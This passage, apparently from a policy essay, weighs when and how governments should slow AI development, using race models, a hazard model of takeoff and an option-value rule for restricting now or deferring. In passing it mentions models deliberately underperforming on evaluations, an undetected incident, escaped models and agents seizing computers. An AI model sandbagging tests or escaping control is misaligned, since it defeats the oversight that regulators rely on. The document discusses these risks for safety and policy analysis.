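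More competitors usually make matters worse. In Gan's example, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies and 81% with four. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that dividing an industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety towards speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, much as in Tan's suicide region. According to the paper, consolidation, limits on resources and binding commitments can each help in some circumstances.

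Voluntary safety audits do not remove the incentive to race. In September 2026, five leading AI developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with the White House that calls for internal controls and independent audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan tests what would happen if such audits led companies to devote 25% of their computing power to safety instead of 5%. They would also increase their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to only about 54%.

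A legal restriction on every American company could end the race among them, but it would not bind China, so the United States would still be restraining itself unilaterally.

### Restriction at home or by agreement

Lifland doubts that safety research, even with AI's help, can make the risk very small in the time the American lead allows, and concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland recommends an immediate pause, which would also show China that the United States was serious.

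Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement that the AI Futures Project cites as a model. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, but people could still use existing safe AI. Because the members would not trust each other, much of the proposal concerns verification.

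Amodei puts more weight on what democratic countries can do themselves. In the September essay, Amodei argued that coordination would give companies time for alignment work without the United States losing its lead. In the November essay, Amodei added that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Because that essay makes few references to international coordination, Lifland infers that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown could reduce the risks that far. Amodei never says so, and coordination with China is still the third step of Amodei's plan.

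Much of this dispute is about how long safety research will take. If a year is enough, the United States might complete it without an agreement. If it takes ten years, a domestic restriction would either end before the research was finished or let China overtake the United States, unless China also slowed down. The preemption models show that the value of an American restriction depends on how China would respond, but they leave open how long the research will take.

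Amodei's plan may make China less likely to cooperate because it combines the slowdown with a ban on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The ban could make it safer for the United States to slow down alone by protecting the American lead, but it also gives China a reason to see the slowdown as a way of holding it back. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's government dismissed the plan. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, nevertheless saw signs of an opening for talks that September. It urged the two governments to begin discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development, though it did not expect a treaty.

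Lifland's proposal to resume development if talks fail resembles the strategy that sustains restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which each firm holds back as long as the other does and races otherwise. The threat of resuming would influence China only if the United States could detect Chinese progress early and lift its own restriction quickly.

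## Restricting early, late or reversibly

If China would need about a year to catch up during an American halt, the United States could delay on its own for about a year before losing its lead. It could use that year before AI fully automates coding, or save it for later, when each advance is likely to be more dangerous. Restrictions also differ in how much of the year they use up and in how easily a government can undo them.

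### Two promises and an unknown

Gan built the model of an 18-month takeoff described earlier partly to find out how a government should spend such a year. In the model, a company's computing power, K, doubles every six months. The company gives a share x to capability research and a share s to safety research, and it serves customers with the rest. At full speed, x is 50%, s is 5% and customers get 45%. Capability, F, rises at the rate

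dF/dt = φ(F)·√(xK),

where φ(F) measures how much the current model speeds up research. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers the hazard of every later model. The hazard per month is

λ = [h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt]·e^(−S).

As before, h(F) is the state hazard and k(F) is the step hazard, both without protection. Adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to S halves the hazard.

Nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. Gan inferred a figure from the AI Futures Project's guess that good regulation could cut the chance of takeover from 75% to 40%. If that regulation amounted to a 12-month pause at the start, a month of safety research at the usual 5% share would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan defines this as a productivity of 1, so at 0.5 the same research produces half as much knowledge.

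The government makes two promises before it knows the true productivity. The first is that the combined hazard from three companies will never exceed 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% per company. The second is that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The second promise covers every level because a rival could overtake the leader at any of them.

Sometimes no policy can meet both the hazard ceiling and the deadline. Without protection, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it 5.8 times. At a productivity of 1, a company that put all its computing power into safety research would need 2.9 months for each halving, or 17.2 months in total. The deadline is 30 months, the 18 months of a full-speed takeoff plus 12. If productivity is below 17.2/30, or about 0.57, there is not enough time for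 the halvings.

### Learn, then replay

Gan proposes a policy with two phases. The company first puts all its computing power into safety research for τ (tau) months, while capability stands still. It then follows the full-speed path exactly, τ months late. Because its computing power has grown in the meantime, it needs a smaller share of it to do the same research:

x₀e^(−Gτ) · K(τ + u) = x₀ · K(u).

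Here x₀ is the usual research share, G is the growth rate of computing power, and u is the number of months since development resumed. The left side is the computing power that the late starter uses for capability research, and the right side is what a full-speed company would use at the same stage. The two sides are equal because K(τ + u) is e^(Gτ) times K(u). After a year's delay, computing power has quadrupled, so the late starter needs only 12.5% of it for capability research instead of 50%, and can put the other 87.5% into safety.

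With a year of learning, this policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69. At exactly 0.69, the first year adds 1.96 to S and the replay adds 2.78, which is just enough to keep the last advance at the ceiling. The chance of catastrophe is then 8%, compared with about 88% at full speed on Gan's formulas. At a productivity of 1, the risk would be 2% with learning and replaying, compared with 75% at full speed.

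The policy reduces the value of AI services over five years by 13%, but that figure understates the loss because customers would get nothing for 30 months. The five-year loss is small only because services become much more valuable later. At full speed, the first five years of services are worth almost 14 times as much as the first two.

A company with no customers for 30 months would also struggle to pay for new chips. If its computing power stopped growing during the year of learning and then grew as usual, the replay would need the full 50% share, and the minimum productivity would rise from 0.69 to about 0.78. If growth never resumed, the company could not repeat the full-speed path.

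Better evidence about safety research would reduce the services lost by keeping the promises. A government that could rule out a productivity below 1 could end the learning phase after 7.5 months. The company would then give 21% of its computing power to capability research, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. This plan reduces services by 4.1% over five years, though still by about half over the first two, and carries a risk of 8%. The first 7.5 months are the same under both plans, so a government could begin the learning phase and decide when to end it based on what it learned.

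### How far to trust the numbers

Gan presents the results as implications of the AI Futures Project's judgements, not as estimates. The table below shows how the minimum productivity changes with some of the assumptions.

| Assumption | Minimum productivity for any policy | Minimum for a year of learning, then replay |
|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months | 0.50 | 0.59 |
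| Safety research becomes three times as productive by the end | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Half of early safety knowledge becomes outdated by the end | 0.49 | 1.07 |

The last row is the most worrying for anyone who wants to restrict early. If half of what researchers learn from today's models does not apply to the final ones, the policy fails even at the productivity Gan inferred. A slower takeoff makes the promises easier to keep, but customers lose 43% of five-year services instead of 13% because they wait longer.

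Gan reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5% instead of 75%, lowering the ceiling in proportion each time, and the minimum productivity did not change. A government that kept the ceiling at 0.0492 under these lower risks would be making a much weaker promise.

Even in the main scenario, a company could stay just below the ceiling for all 30 months and still run a total risk of 1 − e^(−0.0492 × 30), or about 77%. The risk is 8% under learn-then-replay because the hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of that time.

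### What a month of pause is worth

Gan also calculates the value of pausing for a month at different points in the takeoff. Suppose the company afterwards continues along the same path as before. The cumulative hazard that a short pause saves, per month, is

mA − w,

where m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of running the current model during the pause.

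At the start, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so a one-month pause saves 0.117, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by about three percentage points. By month 15, the current model is more dangerous and less hazard lies ahead, so a one-month pause saves about 0.09 − 0.05 = 0.04, or one percentage point. After about month 16, a pause does more harm than good.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts a different cost of delay. While people wait for superintelligence, they continue to die of diseases that it might cure. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would raise this to 1,400. If p₀ is the chance that an immediate launch kills everyone, the best delay in years is

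t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it, and r is the rate at which safety research lowers the risk. If the formula gives a negative number, launching immediately is best. The table applies the formula to an initial risk of 50%.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 50% |
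| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

The delay is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If progress is very slow, waiting brings too little benefit, and if it is very fast, the research is soon finished.

These results depend heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people alive now and leaves future generations to later work. In a simpler model that Bostrom cites, the only goal is humanity's survival, so the only drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. If that chance is 0.1% a year and safety research lowers the risk from AI by 10% a year from a starting point of 50%, it is best to wait 38 years, until the risk is about 1%. Under Bostrom's assumptions, the same rate of progress justifies waiting about nine years and accepting a 19% risk. Häggström regards Bostrom's paper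 as an argument for accelerationism, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

### The case for a late pause

Researchers may learn more about a dangerous system once they can study it. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" after AGI first exists but before its wide deployment. Safety research would advance very quickly for weeks or months and fairly quickly for about another year, before returning to its earlier pace. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is therefore to develop AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years.

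Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models far more informative and worth slowing down to study. The AI Futures Project would also prefer to slow down late in the takeoff, because by then AI could help with alignment and governance. It would slow down earlier if companies could not prevent theft and distillation, since rivals gain less from copying weaker models.

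An early pause can also make a later one harder. Bostrom warns that if people conclude the first pause was pointless, they will be less willing to accept another.

Gan tested whether the benefit of pausing later, when tools for safety research are better, outweighs the risk from hazards that arise before the pause. The test adds a single 12-month pause to the takeoff, during which the computing power for capability research goes to safety research.

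| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Chance of catastrophe if the pause starts at once | If it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

A late pause is clearly better only when stronger models make the research more productive and early knowledge goes out of date. Even then, it lowers the risk by only about three percentage points more than an immediate pause. Bostrom's windfall might be larger than the tripling Gan considers, which would strengthen the case for pausing late.

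Gan and Bostrom also disagree about how dangerous the system is during the pause. In Bostrom's main model, an AGI that developers are still testing poses no danger until they launch it. In Gan's scenario, merely running the final full-speed model carries a hazard of about 0.6 a month, which means a 45% chance of catastrophe in the first month if safety does not improve. A late pause is therefore attractive only if developers can contain the system while they study it.

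A monthly ceiling limits the choice further, because a late pause cannot undo an earlier violation. Under the assumptions in the last row of the table, no 12-month pause of this kind can satisfy Gan's original ceiling. If the government raises the ceiling to 0.15 a month, the pause has to start between months 13.5 and 15.8. That window is about ten weeks long, shorter than the 16 weeks METR took to publish its judgement of Anthropic's mid-July models.

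Safety tests could help a government time its restrictions. In one of Bostrom's models, a new AGI's risk is initially equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and the chance of failing a test equals the risk. The average risk is 50% before a test, about 20% after a pass and about 80% after a failure, leaving aside the safety work done between tests. The best plan is then a rule for responding to the results, not a fixed date.

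### How much delay the proposals would give

The restrictions now under discussion would use only part of the available year. By Lifland's median estimates, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would use less than half of it. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period would use a few weeks. Its six-week postponement of pretraining would use only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. Each of these waits ends automatically, when a model is old enough or when training begins.

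A waiting period also has a limited effect because research continues in the meantime with the previous model. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is longer than a single wait because each new model has to go through one, but it is shorter than all the waits combined. If a runaway takeoff required six more generations of Claude, as Häggström supposes, six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, more than twice the 37-day delay that Gould and Bostock calculate.

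Lifland's estimate for the longer waiting period is also generous, because it applies the rule to every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

Amodei hopes that slowing down could provide an extra year or two for alignment work. Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would provide less. A longer waiting period would come closer, but estimates of the necessary length differ widely. In Gan's scenario, companies would have to use models 21 months old to delay progress by a year, while in Lifland's model a wait of only two or three months delays it by several months. This disagreement is a reason to set the length provisionally and then measure its effect.

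### What a year of delay buys

Two restrictions that cause the same delay can differ greatly in how much safety they provide. Gan compares several rules, adjusting each so that its longest delay to any level of capability is 12 months. The table shows how many percentage points each rule takes off a 75% chance of catastrophe. A negative number means the rule makes catastrophe more likely.

| Rule | Productivity of 1 | Productivity of 0.25 |
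|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety | 58.6 | 15.3 |
| Pause, with research computing power moved to safety | 54.8 | 20.8 |
| Pause, with all computing power serving customers | 12.3 | 6.4 |
| Ceiling on the monthly hazard | 10.5 | −24.5 |
| Lag on the models used for AI research | 6.8 | −12.1 |

The first two rules do best because they move a lot of computing power into safety research early. The ceiling and the lag slow development mainly near the end, when running the models is most dangerous. If safety research is unproductive, the extra months add more danger than protection. However, Gan's ceiling uses a simple method of compliance, and a better-designed one might do better.

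The ranking depends on how safety research improves. If it becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff, the ceiling lowers the risk by 65.0 points, slightly more than the minimum shares do. Advocates of slowing down late expect this situation. They could be right, but a rule that moves computing power into safety early works reasonably well either way.

In the main scenario, taking computing power only from customers and giving it to safety research, while capability research continued at full speed, would lower the risk by 29.1 points. This would use none of the year, so China would gain no time, but customers would lose some services.

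A ceiling also has an unpredictable effect on the lead. If the government sets it to cause a 12-month delay at a productivity of 1, but the true productivity is one half, the delay becomes 25 months, and at one quarter it becomes 52 months. Fixed shares of computing power cause the same delay whatever the productivity, but the level of safety is uncertain instead. In August, the AI Futures Project considered a well-run ceiling on risk the best system in principle, though hard to achieve. By December, it favoured caps on the computing power used for AI research and thought limits based on safety assessments were the wrong approach for now.

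### Making a restriction easier to undo

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This makes a restriction less likely to outlast its purpose. It can also reduce sunk costs before the restriction expires, because owners who expect it to end soon are less likely to close their laboratories. A foreign investor who expects American companies to return to full speed soon also has less reason to build a competing laboratory.

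But the expiry date may arrive while the danger remains. The choice between an expiring law and a permanent one matters most when the legislature is deadlocked, because a legislature that agrees can renew an expiring law or repeal a permanent one. Suppose that keeping an unnecessary restriction for another year costs $10 billion, while dropping a necessary one brings expected losses of $20 billion. In a deadlock, the expiring law is better only if the chance that the restriction is still necessary is less than one in three.

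Renewing a pause can also become a habit. Bostrom points out that the people who decide when to launch superintelligence may never be very old or very sick, so waiting longer will suit them. When their chosen date arrives, a new group with the same reasons to wait may be in charge. A company that pauses voluntarily by using up its own lead avoids this problem, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. Such a pause also needs no regulator, but at present a company's lead is a few months at most.

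A government can tighten or loosen an adjustable limit as well as keep or end it. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a minimum safety share of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies misuse it, and raising it to perhaps 25% once it produces useful safety research. The government would measure the capabilities of companies' internal models and adjust the shares if progress was too fast or too slow. It could also loosen a limit on risk if China accelerated. This approach is similar to Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit.

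Such adjustments require reliable measurements. Companies might train their models to do badly on the tests, although the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this. Officials would also have to act quickly. In Gan's scenario, half of the rise in capability happens in the last three months, so officials who review a limit every six months could miss it completely.

Letting companies continue to serve customers protects their revenue, but computing power used for customers cannot be used for safety research. This is why a pause that gives all the computing power to customers lowers the risk by only 12.3 points in Gan's main scenario, compared with 54.8 for one that moves research computing power to safety. A pause that protects more of companies' revenue may therefore reduce the risk less for the same delay.

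Letting customers use the models also creates loopholes. A company could pay an outside firm to generate training data with the company's models, or train new models on its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would ban both practices. A ban on American companies' training methods would not stop foreign competitors from distilling the models through ordinary customer access.

Growing computing power can reverse some of the delay without legal action. If a company pauses for 12 months at the start of Gan's scenario and then gives capability research its usual 50% share, it finishes only 5.2 months late. This recovery reduces the losses from a pause, but Bostrom warns that computing power and better algorithms could accumulate during a pause and cause a more dangerous surge afterwards. Gan's model largely leaves out this danger because it assumes that the risk of each advance does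 not depend on its speed. A rule that raised the limit gradually would reduce the surge but lengthen the delay.

Some losses from a restriction remain even after a well-timed repeal, such as lives lost to delayed cures or an advantage that a rival keeps. A restriction that is easy to undo also protects less against an irreversible AI catastrophe, because companies have more reason to prepare for a rapid restart and to lobby for early repeal.

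## Which irreversibility should weigh more

Pindyck compares a policy's sunk costs with its sunk benefits, assuming that the government can still act when new information arrives. The rule below allows for a catastrophe that happens before then.

### A rule for two periods

Suppose a government can restrict now or defer until a later date, by which it will have learned whether unrestricted automation is dangerous. Six quantities matter, with all costs in present value:

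- p is the chance that acceleration is dangerous.
- h is the chance that, if it is dangerous, a catastrophe happens before the later date.
- L is the loss from the catastrophe.
- K is the cost of a restriction that stays in place after the later date.
- c is the cost of restricting until then.
- S is the permanent loss from a restriction that turns out to be needless.

If the government restricts now, it pays c. If the news is bad, it keeps the restriction and pays K as well. If the news is good, it lifts the restriction but still suffers S. The expected cost is

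c + pK + (1 − p)S.

If the government defers, it pays nothing when automation is safe. When automation is dangerous, either the catastrophe comes first and costs L, or the government restricts on the later date and pays K. The expected cost is

p[hL + (1 − h)K].

The term pK appears in both expressions and cancels, so restricting now is better if

p·h·(L − K) > c + (1 − p)·S.

The left side is the expected loss that an early restriction prevents. It contains L − K rather than L because a country that suffers the catastrophe never pays for the later restriction. The right side is the cost of restricting in the meantime plus the expected permanent loss from restricting needlessly.

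To illustrate with invented numbers, let p be 20%, h be 5% and S be 2, measuring every cost in units of c so that c = 1. The left side is 0.01 × (L − K) and the right side is 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6, so L − K must exceed 260. If restricting until the later date costs $100 billion, the catastrophe would have to be more than $26 trillion (roughly a fifth of the world's yearly output) worse than a lasting restriction. The botnet that Amodei fears would do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far below that threshold. A permanent loss of human control would probably exceed it many times over.

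The next table shows how large L − K must be for other values of h and S.

| S | h = 1% | h = 5% | h = 20% | h = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 100 | 25 | 10 |
| 2 | 1,300 | 260 | 65 | 26 |
| 20 | 8,500 | 1,700 | 425 | 170 |

The value of h can change quickly. In Gan's 18-month scenario, a three-month deferral carries about a 1.5% chance of catastrophe at the start and about a 65% chance at the end. With S at 2, the threshold would fall from about 870 to 20. S depends mainly on how long the restriction lasts, and is probably small if it lasts a few months but large if it lasts more than about a year.

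A higher p favours restricting because it makes a catastrophe more likely and a needless restriction less likely. When p is 50%, the threshold falls from 260 to 80.

The rule covers a single deferral. If the expected news does not arrive, the government may defer again for the same reasons. After ten deferrals at an h of 5%, a dangerous technology would have had a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe.

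### Why both sides can claim option value

Quasi-option value can support either policy, depending on what the government would do if it learned nothing. Suppose a dangerous technology eventually causes the full loss L if nobody restricts it, and that a lasting restriction costs K whether or not the technology is dangerous.

Some governments would leave AI unrestricted unless they received bad news, so news is useful to them only as a warning. It is worth p(L − K) to a government that has restricted, but only p(1 − h)(L − K) to one that has deferred, because the catastrophe may come before the warning. Restricting now therefore has a quasi-option value of p·h·(L − K), which is the whole left side of the rule.

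Other governments would restrict permanently unless they received good news. News is useful to them only because it can help them avoid a needless restriction. Good news saves them K if they have deferred but only K − S if they have already restricted, so deferring has a quasi-option value of (1 − p)·S.

An advocate of restricting now and an advocate of deferring can both be right that their policy preserves a valuable option, because they are imagining governments with different habits. The rule leads to the same decision for both governments, because the calculation includes both the expected catastrophe and the expected needless loss.

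### A rival, and a government that may not act

The rule so far assumes that an early restriction removes the whole hazard. If a rival keeps developing AI, a fraction q of the hazard remains, and the left side of the rule shrinks to p·h·(1 − q)·(L − K). If half the hazard remains, the threshold doubles to 520. If q is 1, no catastrophe is large enough to justify restricting alone, which is Tan's cancellation result. The rival may also gain something permanent from the restriction. If that gain raises S from 2 to 6 while half the hazard remains, the threshold becomes 1,160.

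The government may also fail to act on what it learns. Let a be the chance that a government that deferred would pass a restriction after bad news, and b the chance that a government that had already restricted would keep its restriction after the same news. If a government that fails to act eventually suffers the full loss, and no rival adds to the hazard, the rule becomes

p·[b − a(1 − h)]·(L − K) > c + (1 − p)·S.

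| Change to the illustration | L − K must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | 260 |
| A rival leaves half the hazard in place | 520 |
| A rival leaves 90% of the hazard in place | 2,600 |
| 80% chance of passing a restriction after bad news (a = 0.8, b = 1) | 54 |
| 80% chance of passing one, and 80% chance of keeping one (a = b = 0.8) | 325 |
| 80% chance of lifting a needless restriction, with K = 20 | 548 |

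Doubt that a legislature will act later is often a reason to restrict early, but only if keeping a law is easier than passing one. A government that would give in to pressure both when passing a restriction and when keeping it gains little by starting sooner.

It is usually easier to keep a law than to pass one, but the same inertia makes a needless restriction hard to lift. Suppose the government has an 80% chance of passing a restriction after bad news, would certainly keep an existing one, and has an 80% chance of lifting a needless one. If K is 20, L − K must exceed 114 to justify restricting now, so inertia favours restricting now. If K is 100, the threshold is 381, so inertia favours deferring. The effect of inertia reverses when K is about 64.

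The last row of the table also covers a restriction that interferes with learning. The government might get no news 20% of the time because nobody has built the models that would reveal the answer. If it keeps the restriction in those cases, it bears K needlessly, just as it would if it failed to repeal the law.

### The case for not passing AI bills

Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, uses option theory to argue that holding back is often the best response when technology advances faster than the law. A regulator has a real option because it can act now or keep its authority for later, when it knows where the problems are, and a badly designed law passed in a hurry could be worse than none.

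This reasoning favours deferral only if the harm in the meantime is tolerable and the regulator can still act afterwards. On both points, Rinehart relies on existing law. The federal government already has more than 500 regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and it has powers to protect consumers and recall products. Rinehart adds that federal rather than state law should deal with speculative risks, and that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks.

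These premises suit the state bills Rinehart had in mind better than they suit automated research. If a chatbot misleads customers, a court can award damages, and a regulator can order changes. AI research automation takes place inside companies, often with models that nobody outside has used, and a recall cannot retrieve an escaped model. Detection helps only if it comes early enough to allow a response, and one of Anthropic's 2026 incidents went unnoticed for seven months. In the rule's terms, Rinehart assumes that h·L is small. If it is, S and c should decide the matter, and Rinehart's conclusion follows.

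Rinehart also points out that keeping the regulator's option open costs companies something, because it leaves them uncertain. Some lobby for federal rules that would bind them, because one clear law is cheaper than many state laws and lawsuits. A clear restriction might therefore cost companies somewhat less than its direct burden suggests.

### Regulation as an investment

Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, apply the same theory but lean the other way. Their Harvard Kennedy School paper treats AI regulation as an investment that comes with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. Rinehart emphasises the option a legislature has before it acts, whereas Gibson and Tang also count the options it has afterwards. If officials can easily revise or abandon a rule, S is small, and adopting the rule gives up little flexibility.

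They also put more weight on L. Because AI might do near-existential harm, they think policymakers should err on the side of caution, then monitor the results and reopen their decisions as evidence arrives. Reopening decisions is the hardest step to guarantee, as the satellite export controls showed.

### Building the capacity to regulate first

A third approach seeks to avoid the choice for now. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose that governments avoid heavy regulation in the short term while preparing to regulate well if it becomes necessary. They start from four assumptions:

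- There is a real possibility that AI will transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, or more, within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to manage their risks and benefits.
- A technology with such military importance will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the technology exists.

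They conclude that governments should spend almost without limit on preparation. They recommend that companies report test results to the government, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that agencies hire experts, evaluate models and help companies prevent theft. These measures would place little burden on companies. They estimate that the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months.

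One objection to restricting now is that governments predict technology badly and then find it hard to change course. For example, in 1992 Congress passed a law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. Laws passed too early can therefore have a large S even if they do little good.

The rule shows why capacity is valuable. Suppose L − K is 260 and preparation raises from 50% to 80% the chance that a deferring government would act on bad news. Preparation then prevents an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.3 × 260, or about 15, which is 15 times the loss from restricting until the later date. Capacity would also help a government that restricts now, since better-informed officials can design a less burdensome restriction and recognise when to lift it.

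But capacity weakens the case for restricting immediately. In the same illustration, the threshold rises from about 25 to 54, so if L − K were 40, the unprepared government should restrict now and the prepared one should defer.

The case for relying on preparation is weakest on timing. Winter and Bullock say that preparation takes years, while Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to be able to replace the best human researchers in 2027. If it takes three years to build capacity and the danger arrives in one, a restriction may be the only way to gain enough time to build that capacity. In April 2026, Winter and Bullock accepted that preparation might no longer be enough if transformative AI were imminent and dire risks to the public were appearing. Forecasts have since moved towards the first condition, but no incident has yet done lasting harm.

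Their plan also leaves out wider emergency powers, because a government might use them to punish opponents or entrench itself. That is a serious reason, but a government with excellent information and no quick way to use it may still act too late. Congress is slow, and Winter and Bullock note that it passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

In a July summary of the proposal, Bullock (2026) argues that people who want strict regulation should still prefer this approach to the status quo. A reader replied that the harder problem is deciding when to use the option.

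### The case for pausing now

Lifland thinks the time has come to use it. He thinks the overall goal should be to prevent anyone from developing existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely.

In the rule's terms, the argument assumes that p and L are very high, that h is rising, and that S is limited because the pause could end if talks with China failed. It also assumes that a pause would make China more likely to slow down too. If that reduced the share of the hazard that a rival leaves in place from 90% to 50%, the threshold in the illustration would fall from 2,600 to 520.

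Winter and Bullock doubt this premise. They are not sure that restricting development in liberal democracies would lower the long-term chance of catastrophe, because research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states. Much of their disagreement with Lifland is therefore about q, the share of the danger that an American restriction cannot remove. Evidence about how China would respond could do more to settle that disagreement than further argument about the value of flexibility.

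*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) offers another reason to act early. It argues that when a risk spreads quickly through connected systems, the harm from postponing regulation often multiplies, while the losses from intervening early often only add up. If damage doubled every month, a six-month delay would multiply it by 64, whereas six months of restriction would cause only about six times the losses of one month.

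The comparison is useful for a danger such as a stolen model that many people copy, or a group of AI agents that takes over more computers. It is less useful for judging how likely such a danger is. Also, not every harm from a restriction grows steadily. For example, a laboratory may survive five difficult months and then close permanently in the sixth.

### If nobody agrees on the numbers

Nobody has measured p or h, so a critic could say that the rule only organises guesses. For cases like this, Gibson and Tang discuss breakeven analysis, which asks how high an unknown quantity would have to be to change the decision. Rearranging the original rule gives

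p > (c + S) / [h(L − K) + S].

If L − K is 1,000 and c and S are as before, restricting now is worthwhile when p is above 25% for an h of 1%, above 5.8% for an h of 5%, and above 1.5% for an h of 20%. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, which give a rough sense of the range of p, run from about 5% to 75%. At an h of 5%, all but the lowest estimates would justify restricting now, while at 1% only the highest clearly would. The dispute over when to restrict may therefore be more about how soon the danger will arrive than about how dangerous AI is.

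The size of L − K is also in dispute, even for human extinction. With Bostrom's life expectancies of 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with a safe one, a permanent ban on a fatal superintelligence saves each person 40 years. A ten-year restriction that made it safe would save each person about 1,100 years, after allowing for those who would die while it was in force. A restriction is therefore worth far more if it leads to a safe system than if it never ends. The same life expectancies imply, in Bostrom's simplest comparison, that people live longer on average if superintelligence is launched immediately than if it is never launched, unless the chance of extinction is above 97%.

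Counting future generations would make L much larger, and some people argue that an infinite loss outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that the benefits may be just as large, because powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. An enormous L cannot settle the matter if a restriction might also lead to an enormous loss. The better policy is then the one that makes such losses less likely overall, so the choice again depends on h and q.

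Cass Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) gives two reasons for special precautions against the worst case. People tend not to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and sometimes nobody can assign probabilities. Both reasons apply to AI and are good grounds for not treating an unmeasured h as zero, but they don't determine its value.

### If every choice is irreversible

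Another objection is that irreversibility cannot guide a choice because everything is irreversible. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, agrees that everything is irreversible in the sense that time runs in only one direction. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working will never get those hours back.

Sunstein therefore separates two meanings of "irreversible" that people often combine. Economists call an investment irreversible if its cost is sunk, while environmentalists usually mean that a loss is grave as well as permanent. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but nobody thinks it calls for special precautions. In the decision rule, S measures the sunk cost of a needless restriction and L measures how grave a catastrophe would be, and neither gets extra weight for being called irreversible.

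Some losses also have no real substitute. People who mourn an extinct species, or a person who died waiting for a cure, do not think money could replace what was lost. Measuring such losses in multiples of c can make them look interchangeable. Sunstein accepts this point but notes that people must still make trade-offs between such losses, and that precautions can destroy irreplaceable things too. Sunstein's *Paralyzing Principle* adds that precaution against every risk would forbid every step, including doing nothing.

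American courts have faced a similar problem. For years, some appeals courts presumed that environmental damage was irreparable and that judges should normally order a project to stop. They made an exception if stopping it would cause irreparable harm, for example by preventing loggers from removing diseased trees before the infection spread. In 1987 the Supreme Court rejected the presumption and told judges to balance the harms. It added that when environmental injury is likely, the balance will usually favour protecting the environment.

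A presumption for or against restricting AI would have the same defect as the one the Court rejected. The possible loss of human control should still weigh more than the sunk costs of a restriction if a short restriction would remove much of the hazard and those costs are mostly recoverable. If a rival would keep most of the hazard in place, or the restriction would probably last for years without making AI safer, the sunk costs should weigh more.

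### If nobody will use the option

An option is worthless to someone who will never use it. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, explain why companies often fail to abandon bad projects. A company can show that a project works, but not that it would still fail with more time and money. The managers' careers also depend on continuing. Employees at one technology firm spoke of a "death row" of projects that the firm had formally recognised should end but that kept surviving. A valuation that assumes the company will abandon such projects on time will overstate their worth.

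Under either policy, governments cannot rely on tests to settle whether automated research will become dangerous. Supporters of a restriction can always ask for another year because no test can prove that the research will never become dangerous, and opponents can always ask for one more evaluation, since tests of today's models cannot prove that the next ones will be dangerous. Bostrom similarly argues that the value of safety tests depends on whether the people in charge are willing and able to let the results change their decisions.

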